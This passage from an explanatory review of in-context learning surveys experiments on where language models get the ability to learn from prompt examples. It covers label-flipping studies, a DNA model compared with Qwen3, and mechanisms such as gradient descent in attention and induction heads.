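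In the strongest pairs, the team then replaced the last token of the second phrase with a random token, and they continued training GPT-2 models on the altered text. For comparison, they trained other models on clean text and on text with the same number of randomly chosen tokens replaced. In a third control, they replaced tokens that distant text helps to predict but that aren't part of a parallel structure. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense and recognising palindromes, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. The next table gives few-shot accuracy in percentage points above guessing for three of the four model sizes.

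| Parameters | Clean text | Random tokens replaced | Other long-range links replaced | Parallel structures replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 345 million | 34.8 | 34.9 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| 744 million | 38.6 | 42.6 | 37.6 | 24.3 |
| 1.6 billion | 38.7 | 41.2 | 37.6 | 24.0 |

Averaged over all four sizes, replacing parallel structures removed 51.1% of this accuracy, and replacing random tokens removed 1.5%. When the team fine-tuned the models on 128 examples, training their weights on the task, models from both kinds of altered text did equally well. The models trained on text without the parallel structures could therefore still do the tasks, but they had lost much of their ability to work out the task from the prompt.

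Exact repetition accounts for only part of the effect. When Chen and colleagues kept the repetitions in the training text and replaced only the other parallel structures, the models still lost 37.9% of their accuracy. They lost 81.8% of it even on a task that only required copying the input, so practice with one kind of pattern apparently helps with others.

This is the most direct evidence that ordinary text contains the practice the metalearning explanation requires. But the team couldn't afford to train models from scratch, so they further trained GPT-2, which could already learn in context. GPT-2 also learned from the random tokens that patterns in a text often break off. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model would never acquire the ability from text without parallel structures. The loss of ability was also smaller in larger models, falling from 52% at 345 million parameters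 to 38% at 1.6 billion, so we can't assume it would be as large in today's models.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a gentler intervention that changes the loss but not the text. For example, if "Mr. Dursley" has appeared before, predicting "Dursley" after the next "Mr." doesn't count toward the loss, because the model could copy the earlier continuation. This rule excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. The model could still learn from examples in its prompt to do tasks that copying can't solve. For such tasks, practice in exact copying seems unnecessary, and the results for GPT-2 suggest that repetition alone isn't enough.

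### A model trained on DNA

DNA also contains repeats and recurring patterns, but nobody wrote it to communicate. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen3, a family of language models, with Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next nucleotide (A, C, G or T) in DNA. Some earlier DNA models also learned from examples, but their developers, unlike Evo2's, had deliberately trained them on demonstrations.

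The largest Evo2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides. The largest Qwen3 model in the comparison has 14 billion parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens of text. The two took roughly similar amounts of computation to train. These Qwen3 models had no later training to follow instructions.

They needed tasks that both families could attempt, so they created 100 functions that turn one string of eight bits into another. Thirty are single operations, such as reversing the string or flipping every bit, and the other seventy combine two operations. The two lines below show the same prompt for Evo2 and for Qwen3, with a single example of the function that flips every bit:

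```
AACACCACCCACAACAGACCCAAAC
7737337333737737973337773
```

In the first line, A means 0, C means 1 and G marks the end of the example. The first eight letters are the input 00101101, the next eight are the output 11010010, and the eight after the G are a new input. The right continuation is CAAACCCA. In the second line, 7, 3 and 9 have the same roles, and the right continuation is 37773337.

The team chose the symbols at random for each trial, so a model couldn't rely on what it had learned about particular nucleotides or digits. Nothing marked where an input ended and its output began. The new input was never one of the examples, and an answer counted as correct only if all eight bits were right. The team ran eight trials of each function at each number of examples, from 1 to 128. The table shows few-shot accuracy in percent, with standard errors of about 2 to 4 percentage points.

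| Model | 1 example | 8 examples | 32 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo2, 1 billion parameters | 13.1 | 18.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Evo2, 7 billion | 14.5 | 22.6 | 29.8 | 41.0 |
| Evo2, 40 billion | 15.0 | 21.6 | 28.9 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 13.4 | 19.5 | 16.8 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 13.1 | 16.4 | 20.4 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 13.5 | 15.4 | 24.8 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 13.5 | 19.6 | 27.9 | 32.2 |
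| Qwen3, 14 billion | 14.0 | 20.6 | 25.5 | 33.8 |

In both families, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. Each doubling of the number of examples added an average of 3.7 points for the largest Evo2 and 2.8 for the largest Qwen3, although the smaller Qwen3 models sometimes got worse before they improved. Size helped throughout the Qwen3 family, but Evo2 gained almost nothing between 7 and 40 billion parameters.

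The models could reach 13% to 15% accuracy after one example, despite there being 256 possible answers, because about a quarter of the right answers were all zeros or all ones and the models often gave such answers when they had few examples. Breslow and colleagues therefore compared the models with a baseline that always gives the most common output in the prompt. To beat it, a model has to use the new input and not just the earlier outputs. The baseline didn't improve with more examples. The largest Evo2 significantly outperformed it from 16 examples onward, as did all but the smallest Qwen3 model at 128 examples.

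The two families did well on different functions. The largest Evo2 flipped every bit correctly in 62.5% of trials, and the largest Qwen3 in none. Qwen3 was 37.5 percentage points more accurate at finding the less common bit. With only eight trials per function, these percentages are rough. In general, Qwen3's accuracy fell faster as more input bits affected the output. For functions that depend on four bits, Evo2's accuracy was above 40% and Qwen3's was below 20%.

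Evo2's higher scores don't show that it's better at in-context learning than Qwen3. Its training data consist of long sequences of the same four symbols, much like these prompts, whereas long strings of two or three digits are rare in text. Qwen3 failed to copy the input in most trials, but its base models easily learn to do so when arrows and line breaks separate the examples. Qwen3's scores rose sharply when the team used actual zeros and ones, but that comparison would have favored Qwen3, because its training text contains examples of bit manipulation. The team presents the result as proof that Evo2 can learn in context, not that it learns better than Qwen3.

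The families also differ in architecture. Qwen3 is a standard transformer, while Evo2 combines attention layers with convolutions, a design that does better than a plain transformer on long DNA sequences. So we can't attribute the differences in their scores to the training data alone. Because Evo2 has attention layers, its success also doesn't show that a network without them would have learned in context from the same data.

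Breslow's team also tested whether the 7-billion-parameter Evo2 could recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. They left out promoters with an obvious marker called the TATA box and used runs of randomly chosen nucleotides as labels. With one example, Evo2's accuracy was 48.2%, about the same as guessing. It rose to 63.6% with 16 examples and 68.6% with 256. When the team shuffled the labels of the 16 examples, accuracy fell to 50.2%, so the model had been using the connection between the sequences and their labels.

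### Is text a cause or an instance?

People have known since 2001 that in-context learning doesn't require training on text, but the earlier non-text experiments used hand-built episodes. Evo2 matters more for the metalearning explanation because nobody arranged its training data into tasks. Irie and Gershman write that "internet-scale text" could supply the practice language models need, and Evo2 shows that another kind of natural data can supply it too.

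Text from the internet isn't always sufficient either, at least for small models. Shin's model trained on 150 billion tokens of online communities and news learned very little from examples, although its corpus was as large as the blog model's. Internet-scale text is therefore better seen as one example of suitable data than as the cause of in-context learning. The more likely cause is many different patterns that begin early in a sequence and help predict what comes later, including many that are too rare or too changeable for the weights to store.

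Breslow and colleagues suggest that DNA and language may share the properties that matter for in-context learning, but they didn't test this guess by removing patterns from Evo2's training data. The scale of training may also be essential, since even the smallest Evo2 model was trained on a trillion nucleotides.

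## Do language models learn from examples or recognise tasks they already know?

Language models do both. Even small models can recognise a familiar task from the examples in a prompt, often about as well when half the example answers are wrong. Larger models can also learn a new connection between inputs and answers, although their training still influences their predictions when the prompt contradicts it.

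The distinction matters because the metalearning explanation relies on error feedback, and a model that ignores the answers in its prompt uses none. Such a model would have learned many tasks from its training text, and the examples would only help it choose one. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns from the examples or recognises tasks it already knows.

### One prompt with true, random and flipped labels

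Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews, each followed by a label, and then a fifth review for the model to label. An experimenter can keep the reviews and change only the labels.

| Review | True labels | Random labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm and funny film | positive | positive | negative |
| Two hours I will never get back | negative | positive | positive |
| The whole cast is superb | positive | negative | negative |
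| Dull from start to finish | negative | negative | positive |
| A joy to watch | ? | ? | ? |

The random labels come from coin tosses, so about half are right. In another version, the experimenter writes "foo" for positive and "bar" for negative, so the labels have no meaning by themselves.

Task recognition means using the examples to identify a task the model learned in training. A model that could only do this would call the last review positive in all three columns, because the reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to identify the task. Task learning means acquiring a new mapping from the examples, and a model that could only do this would follow whatever labels the examples used. A model might also learn from the labels but start with a strong expectation, or prior, that "positive" means praise. The next table shows what each kind of model should answer for "A joy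 to watch".

| Model | True | Random | Flipped | "foo" and "bar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only recognises tasks | positive | positive | positive | a guess |
| Only learns from the labels | positive | a guess | negative | foo |
| Learns, with a strong prior | positive | positive, but less confidently | positive after a few examples, negative after many | foo |

Most experiments of this kind measure few-shot accuracy. Some also measure the probability the model assigns to the right label, which is closer to the training loss.

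### Do the labels matter at all?

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, examples with random labels instead of correct ones. They tested the models on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 examples. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, kept 97% of the benefit of the examples on multiple-choice questions, though its performance on classification fell by nearly 10%.

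Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Models given inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, did about as well as models given no examples. Min and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly show what the inputs are like, which answers are possible and how inputs and answers are laid out. They say their results suggest that language models don't learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means capturing the connection between inputs and labels.

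This fits a theoretical result in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023), which proves that if training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can pick up one of those tasks from a reasonable number of examples, and that it does so more by identifying the task than by learning it. Some of this recognition may be memory of the test data. *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024) found that examples bring out memorised training data, and that inputs without their labels do this best.

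The results for MetaICL, one of the six models in the random-label experiments, seem especially hard to reconcile with the metalearning explanation. MetaICL is a version of GPT-2 that was explicitly metatrained through further training on many labelled datasets arranged as prompts. Random labels lowered its score by only 0.1 to 0.9 points, although it should have lost the most if metalearning teaches a model to use feedback. Min and colleagues suspect that metatraining made it more likely to use the simplest features of the examples and ignore the rest. Irie and Lake's experiment suggests why. Their network needed the demonstrations because the meaning of the made-up command "jump" changed between episodes. In ordinary datasets "positive" presumably always means positive, so MetaICL could store that meaning in its weights and had little need for the labels in the prompt.

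Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that an average over many datasets hides large differences between them. They varied the percentage $s$ of correct labels in the prompt and fitted a line to the accuracy $y$:

$$y=\beta_0+\beta_1 s$$

Over 17 classification datasets, the slope $\beta_1$ was 0.309 in their own set-up, so each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points. At that rate, random labels in a two-way task would lower accuracy by about 15 points, and flipped labels by about 31. The slope for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, for a hate speech dataset. Where it was below 0.1, the models could barely do the task even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower accuracy much. This weakens the original result considerably, because some of the apparent insensitivity to labels was due to the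 models failing at the task.

### Larger models and meaningless labels

Flipped labels are a harder test than random ones because they contradict what a model learned in training. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models 16 flipped examples per class and scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the prompt perfectly would score close to 0%. Small models mostly stayed at or above the 50% expected from guessing, and the largest GPT-3 fell only to about 50%. But text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing all its usual answers would have given a score of 9.7%, so it followed the flipped labels most of the time but not always. The lowest score for PaLM, a family of Google models, was 31%.

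Larger models also did better with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored at chance with such labels, while the one with 540 billion scored well above it.

Wei and colleagues also tested versions of PaLM that Google had trained further to follow instructions. These did better than the original models with meaningless labels, but none scored below chance with flipped ones. The extra training seems to have strengthened the models' ability to learn from labels, but strengthened their reliance on the labels' usual meanings more.

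*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used two kinds of label to measure recognition and learning separately. With random labels, a model can only recognise the task, because the pairing of inputs and labels carries no information. The model has to learn which label goes with which class when the labels are numbers, letters or symbols assigned afresh for every prompt. The team tested GPT-3 and two other model families on 16 datasets.

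With random labels, accuracy barely changed with model size or the number of examples. The smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, was about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With abstract labels, accuracy rose with both. The largest GPT-3 did about as well with 16 abstractly labelled examples as with 16 ordinary ones, but small models gained almost nothing from extra examples. That would explain why experiments mostly on smaller models found that models made so little use of the labels.

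But using abstract labels may require less learning than it seems. A model that recognises film reviews and can already tell praise from criticism only has to learn which of two symbols stands for praise, which is one bit of information. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that success with abstract labels could be "an advanced form" of task recognition. A task in which the model also has to discover what separates the classes would provide better evidence of learning.

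Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, built such a task from private messages between two of the paper's authors, asking the model who wrote each one. The messages could not have been in any training text, so although a model might know what authorship tests are like, it had to learn these two people's habits from the prompt. Nearly all the models did better than chance, and in the LLaMa-2 family accuracy rose with the number of examples and with model size. Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, also conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation, though they don't think it amounts to an independent symbolic algorithm. The bitstring tasks in the last section are further evidence of learning, since the models had to infer both the function and the meaning of the symbols.

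Kossen and colleagues also repeated the random-label test, measuring probabilities as they added examples up to the context limit. When a model could do a task at all, random labels almost always made its predictions worse. For the largest LLaMa-2 on film reviews, true labels raised the average log probability of the right answer by 0.51 compared with random ones, so the model typically gave that answer about 1.7 times as much probability. Accuracy often changed much less, so part of the disagreement with Min and colleagues comes from the two teams measuring different things.

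### What a strong prior predicts

A defender of the metalearning explanation can reply that a good learner should rely on its prior. In ordinary text, "positive" almost always goes with praise. A model that dropped this association after a few odd examples would predict text badly, and training would correct the error.

We can work this out for the film reviews with Bayes' rule. Suppose an ideal learner can tell praise from criticism and considers three possibilities. The labels have their normal meaning (with a prior probability of 0.998), they are flipped (0.001), or they are coin tosses (0.001). Suppose also that under a normal or flipped meaning, 10% of labels are mistakes. Each flipped example is then nine times as likely under the flipped meaning as under the normal one, so after $n$ of them

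$$\frac{P(\text{flipped})}{P(\text{normal})}=\frac{0.001}{0.998}\times 9^{n}$$

The table shows the probability that this learner gives to "positive" for "A joy to watch".

| Flipped examples in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The learner still answers "positive" after three examples but changes its answer after a fourth. An experimenter who stopped at three would wrongly conclude that it ignores labels.

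Suppose the same learner sees 16 examples with exactly half of the labels wrong. These labels don't favour the flipped meaning over the normal one, but they are evidence that labels were assigned at random. The probability of "positive" falls from 0.90 to 0.59, which is still above one half, so the learner's answer stays the same. Random labels would therefore sharply reduce its confidence without affecting its accuracy. A learner that uses every label can thus produce roughly the pattern found in the experiments on accuracy and on probabilities.

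Recognition is then the limiting case of learning under a strong prior, because a learner that gave no probability to unfamiliar meanings could only choose among tasks it already knew. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) interprets the results with flipped and meaningless labels as Bayesian updating of this kind. This view also fits the argument of Riechers and colleagues that performance on any task in the prompt depends on the whole collection of training tasks.

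The reply would explain nothing if we could only infer a model's prior from its mistakes. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) measured a prior more directly. They asked text-davinci-002 to predict the outputs of an unknown function before giving it any examples, and found that it expected increasing functions with positive values. They then gave it five tasks in a single prompt, each with five points from a different line, and the lines mostly sloped downward. After two tasks, the model expected decreasing functions with negative values, and its errors on new tasks became smaller. It had therefore learned from the answers in the prompt what kind of task to expect next.

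### Which results would count against metalearning?

The metalearning explanation predicts how a model's answers should change as examples accumulate, because even a very strong prior only delays an ideal learner in following them. If the learner above started with odds of a billion to one against flipped labels, it would still change its answer after ten flipped examples. Without this prediction, the explanation could fit any result by assuming a suitable prior.

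Kossen and colleagues found that under flipped labels, models' predictions became more accurate than chance but remained much less certain than under normal labels. This gap in certainty levelled off instead of closing, even when examples filled the whole context. With arbitrary labels such as A and B, the models learned more slowly than with normal labels and faster than with flipped ones, as a prior would predict. The plateau is evidence against the idea that these models are ideal Bayesian learners that give flipped labels a low but nonzero prior probability.

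It's weaker evidence against metalearning, which should produce only a learner adapted to its training data. Text that consistently calls good films bad must be very rare, so the outer loop would have done little to prepare models for it. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* suggests another cause, that simpler associations between labels and tasks interfere with learning from the examples. An experimenter could test whether rarity is the cause by training models on text in which labels change meaning more often. If the plateau remained, that would seriously weaken this defence of metalearning. There is some reason to expect the plateau to shrink, since Chan and colleagues found that giving each handwritten character several possible labels strengthened in-context learning.

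The metalearning explanation would face a more serious problem if large models couldn't learn arbitrary labels, such as A and B, however many examples they got. A prior about the word "positive" couldn't explain that failure. The evidence so far suggests that large models can learn such labels, though the failures of small models show that next-token training alone isn't enough to produce this ability.

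Kossen and colleagues also found that when the labels switched from normal to flipped halfway through a prompt, the models gave more weight to the recent examples. They count this as another departure from conventional learning, but it may be sensible for a learner trained on text, because documents change subject and recent words are often the best guide to the next one.

### Tests on newer models

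GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMa-2 are now several generations old. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and two smaller models on nine artificial tasks, such as checking a route through a maze or deciding whether one string is the reverse of another. Each model made 1.89 million test predictions. Most of the tasks used strings of arbitrary symbols, to limit how much a model's knowledge of language could help it.

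Accuracy rose with more examples and usually peaked at 50 to 100, far more than the 16 used in many earlier tests. In one maze task, when prompts contained examples but no instructions, the models' average accuracy rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with a hundred. The 9% is below the 50% expected from guessing because answers in the wrong format counted as errors, so some of the gain came from learning the format, but the rise from 50% to 77% can't have. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, the models eventually did almost as well as with real instructions, which also suggests they were using the examples.

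But the models' accuracy fell when the test items came from a different distribution than the examples, particularly when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Scores also varied widely between tasks that are formally similar. The best average was 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string, but only 63% for checking a complete route through a maze. The maximum possible score on the pattern task was 95%, because some labels were deliberately wrong. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is real learning but is not robust.

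That verdict depends on a demanding definition of learning, under which a learner's error must stay low for any distribution of test items. The conventional methods in the study, such as decision trees, also got worse on all but one task when the distribution changed. They beat the language models' average in about half of the comparisons, but they had 2,000 training examples, while the prompts had at most 100. A substring search and a maze are similar in automata theory, but a learner that starts from internet text could easily find one much more familiar than the other. It is harder to dismiss the finding that GPT-4o did at least as well on average when every example in the prompt had a negative label, which should make it difficult to learn what distinguishes the two classes. Most of those prompts also described the task, so the examples may have added little beyond the format.

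Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (February 2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, examined a different weakness, which is that models often fail to use a structure they have learned from the prompt. They placed 16 or 25 unrelated words at random on a hidden grid and wrote a prompt listing the words along a walk from neighbour to neighbour. As the walk got longer, the vectors inside open models such as Gemma 3 came to reflect the grid, with neighbouring words close together. The models can't have recognised the grid from training, because its arrangement was random. They were good at continuing the walk, but when it was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply, they often failed, even though their vectors reflected the grid just as well.

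In a harder test, the prompt gave the walk first, then examples of a rule such as "go two steps down the grid". Each example showed only the words at the start and end of a move, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The open models did poorly. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did much better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, the Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly. They could therefore learn the rule from examples, but struggled to work out the grid from the walk and use it.

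Each word in the walk shows whether a model's last prediction was right, so the open models had learned something new from feedback. They could use what they learned mainly to keep predicting the same sequence, perhaps because next-token training gives them the most practice at that. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025, and may not fail on grids.

### Learning when the prompt contains no answers

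People now prompt language models mostly with instructions. A request to translate "good morning" into French contains no solved example, so the model has no earlier answer to compare with a prediction. "The Broader Spectrum of In-Context Learning" points out that instructions alone sometimes work nearly as well as examples. It also notes that introducing the answer as the work of a "masterful French translator" improved translation more than a few simple examples did, and that a list of unsolved problems can help a model solve the next one.

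Metalearning can still describe this, although delayed error feedback doesn't. In training, a title such as "Lentil soup" comes before a recipe, and the model predicts the recipe better if it uses the title. The outer loop therefore trains the model to use the title, even though the title is not an answer to anything. For an ideal predictor, an instruction and a solved example are both evidence about what kind of text comes next. If so, feedback in the prompt is one source of useful information among others, and Irie and Gershman's emphasis on it is too narrow for language models as people use them.

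Many of these prompts probably work through recognition. An instruction to translate into French is useless to a model that hasn't learned French, and unsolved problems may only indicate which skill to use. The paper suggests that unsolved problems could also help with an unfamiliar task, if training has narrowed down enough what the task might be. Explanations can similarly narrow down the task when added to solved examples. If a prompt labels the number 8 "yes", the rule might be that the number is even, below ten, or a cube. Adding "because it is two cubed" shows that the rule is about cubes.

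A definition can teach a model something new without any examples. If a prompt defines an invented word and the model then answers questions about it correctly, "The Broader Spectrum of In-Context Learning" counts that as learning, which seems right. But an instruction may not fully override a strong prior. Kossen and colleagues told models that the labels were flipped. This helped when the prompt had few examples, but it stopped making a difference as the number of examples grew, and the models never fully adopted the flipped labels.

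## What learning procedure runs inside the model?

Attention can learn from a prompt in at least two ways while the weights stay frozen. One layer of simplified attention can perform a step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, and small transformers learn to do this when trained on regression problems. Pairs of attention heads can also find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, and there is good evidence that language models use this method. Nobody has shown that a language model trained on text learns from its prompt by gradient descent.

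### One attention layer, one step of gradient descent

Suppose a prompt contains two solved examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks for the output for the input 3. The unstated rule is to double the input, so the right answer is 6.

Ordinary gradient descent would fit a model $y=wx$ to the examples by changing $w$. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, one step of size $\eta$ changes the weight by

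$$\Delta w=-\eta\sum_i (w_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

With a starting weight of $w_0=0$ and a step size of 0.1, the weight increases by $0.1\times(2\times1+4\times2)=1$. The new weight is 1, so the model predicts 3.0 for the input 3, which is half the right answer of 6.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found weights with which an attention layer makes the same prediction. They simplified attention by leaving out the softmax, the function that turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Each example is a single token that holds both the input and the answer, and the question is a token that holds 3 and a placeholder of 0. The layer's weights pick out the input $x$ as the key and the query. The value is $w_0x-y$, the error that the starting weight makes on that example. For the two examples, this gives the following numbers.

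| Example | Key | Value | Score (key × query of 3) | Value × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | −2 | 3 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | −4 | 6 | −24 |

The last column adds up to −30. The layer multiplies this by the step size of 0.1 and adds the result to the placeholder, which becomes −3. A final change of sign gives 3.0, as before.

The two routes agree because they do the same multiplications in a different order. Gradient descent first adds up the products of errors and inputs, and then multiplies the total by 3. Attention multiplies each input by 3 first and adds up afterwards. (The sum over examples follows the version of the construction in Irie and Gershman. Von Oswald's team divides by the number of examples, so the same step size would give 1.5.)

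A second layer can take a second step because the first layer also changes the example tokens. It subtracts from each answer the prediction made with the new weight of 1, so (1, 2) becomes (1, 1) and (2, 4) becomes (2, 2). A second layer with the same weights then raises the prediction for the query to 4.5, and a third raises it to 5.25. With a step size of 0.2, a single layer would have reached 6. The best step size differs from task to task, but the outer loop can find one that works well on average.

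### The same layer as a network with fast weights

Gradient descent adds up the examples before it uses the query, so a network that reads them one at a time only needs to keep a running total. Here, the total of value times key starts at 0, falls to −2 after the first example and to −10 after the second. Multiplying −10 by the query of 3 gives −30 again.

Real keys and values are lists of numbers, so the product becomes an outer product, $v\otimes k$, a table that contains every number in $v$ multiplied by every number in $k$. Irie and Gershman show that attention without softmax can always be rewritten this way:

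$$y_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}v_\tau\,(k_\tau\cdot q_t)=W_t\,q_t,\qquad W_t=W_{t-1}+v_t\otimes k_t$$

Like a weight matrix, the table $W_t$ turns the query into an output, but it changes with every token. The matrices that produce the keys, values and queries stay fixed after training, like the slow network in Schmidhuber's 1991 design. Whether in-context learning changes a network's weights therefore depends partly on whether one counts $W_t$ among them.

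The rewriting also means that attention without softmax is a recurrent network, with $W_t$ as its state. This state has a fixed size and contains everything the layer will ever use, so the layer can discard the old keys and values. With softmax, the layer has to keep every key until the query arrives, because it compares the query with all the keys at once. This comparison lets it pick out one item sharply from among many. Irie and Gershman point out that without softmax, a memory that grows with the text is no more powerful than one of fixed size.

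### What small transformers learn to do

Von Oswald's team chose these weights by hand, which shows that they exist but not that training finds them. To test that, the team trained a single attention layer without softmax on random linear functions of ten inputs, with ten noise-free examples per function and a new function every time. They then compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent at the best step size.

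The trained layer and the layer with hand-chosen weights had the same loss and made nearly the same predictions. When the test inputs were larger than those in training, both got worse in the same way. The two sets of weights also matched after correcting for scale, and averaging them gave a layer with the same loss. This is convincing evidence that the trained layer uses the same procedure as the hand-chosen one, although a layer this simple has few other ways to solve the problem.

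The match is looser in more realistic transformers. Networks with two or five layers did better than two or five steps of plain gradient descent. The team could reproduce their behaviour with a variant called GD++, which transforms the inputs between steps:

$$x_j\leftarrow(I-\gamma XX^{\top})\,x_j$$

Here $X$ contains all the example inputs. The transformation shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so they don't dominate the next step. For five layers, however, the team had to fit a separate step size and $\gamma$ for each layer, and these ten adjustable numbers make a good match less impressive. With softmax, the transformers still learned well but agreed less closely with gradient descent.

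Text also doesn't put each input and its answer in one token. When the team separated them, a two-layer transformer matched one step of gradient descent instead of two. Its first layer had apparently learned to copy each answer into the token with its input, which left only the second layer to carry out a step. The team could train this version only when the first layer had softmax.

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer from scratch on linear functions of 20 inputs, and never on text. The model had the GPT-2 architecture, with 12 layers and 22.4 million parameters, and training ran for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each. They measured in-context learning by the squared error as the number of examples in the prompt grew, on a scale where always answering zero scores about 1. The error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after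 40. Least squares, the optimal method, finds the exact coefficients once it has 20 examples.

One step of gradient descent is far less accurate than this. Starting from zero, with the best possible step size, it would still have an average error of about 0.34 after 40 examples. The 12-layer transformer must therefore use a better method, but we can't tell from its predictions alone whether it takes many improved steps or reaches the least-squares answer another way. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* found that small transformers behaved like gradient descent on such problems and larger ones like least squares.

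Garg and colleagues ruled out one simple alternative, that the transformer finds the most similar examples and averages their answers. They kept the sign of each input coordinate the same across all the examples, so the question was usually unlike any of them. The error rose only to 0.062 after 20 examples and 0.004 after 40. But on inputs that varied much more in some directions than in others, the transformer stopped improving after about ten examples, so the procedure it had learned was partly adapted to its training data.

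### Induction heads

The other well-studied mechanism came from research on language models. An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own keys, queries and values. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied pairs of heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has just reached "Mrs" again. Treat each word as one token.

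1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now also records that the token before it was "Mrs".
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, starts from the new "Mrs" and searches for a position that records "Mrs" as the token before it. It finds "Dursley".
3. The induction head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

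The same rule applies to any pair of tokens, even two that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identified induction heads by running a model on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures how much loss falls along the context, not few-shot accuracy. It tracks the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens in language models of many sizes. The gap was less than 0.15 early in training, jumped to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then hardly changed. Induction heads formed during the same window. Models with only one layer showed neither the heads nor the jump, as expected, since an induction head needs the output of an earlier layer.

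The team then altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the token before it, which lets a single layer form induction heads. With this change, one-layer models also showed the improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier in training. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all the fall in loss.

The models' errors also fit this account. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, models got much better at predicting "Dursleys" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" twice before.

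For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence. They had about 15 snapshots of each model's training, and they acknowledged that a more general skill, such as combining the work of several layers, could have developed at the same time and caused both changes. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Without their induction heads, pretrained models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion parameters did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. Induction heads are necessary for that task, but these sequences are much simpler than most few-shot prompts.

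*Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (Breslow, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats copying and falling loss as weaker phenomena than few-shot learning, in which a model has to infer how inputs map to answers. Exact copying can't flip the bits of a string that has never appeared in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads can also match tokens that are similar rather than identical, and they observed some of the same heads performing more abstract tasks. Matching by similarity could be enough for much of classification. If "A joy to watch" resembles "A warm and funny film", copying the earlier label gives the right answer.

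Copying and gradient descent are also more similar than they sound. Suppose each token is represented by a list with a 1 in its own place and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. If every token in the story is an input and the token after it is the answer, one step of gradient descent from zero weights scores each candidate after "Mrs" by how often it has followed "Mrs" so far. "Dursley" gets two points and everything else gets none. An induction head does essentially the same thing. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads may be a special case of learning by gradient descent, and for this simple representation, an induction head can be described equally well as copying or as gradient descent.

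### The step to language models

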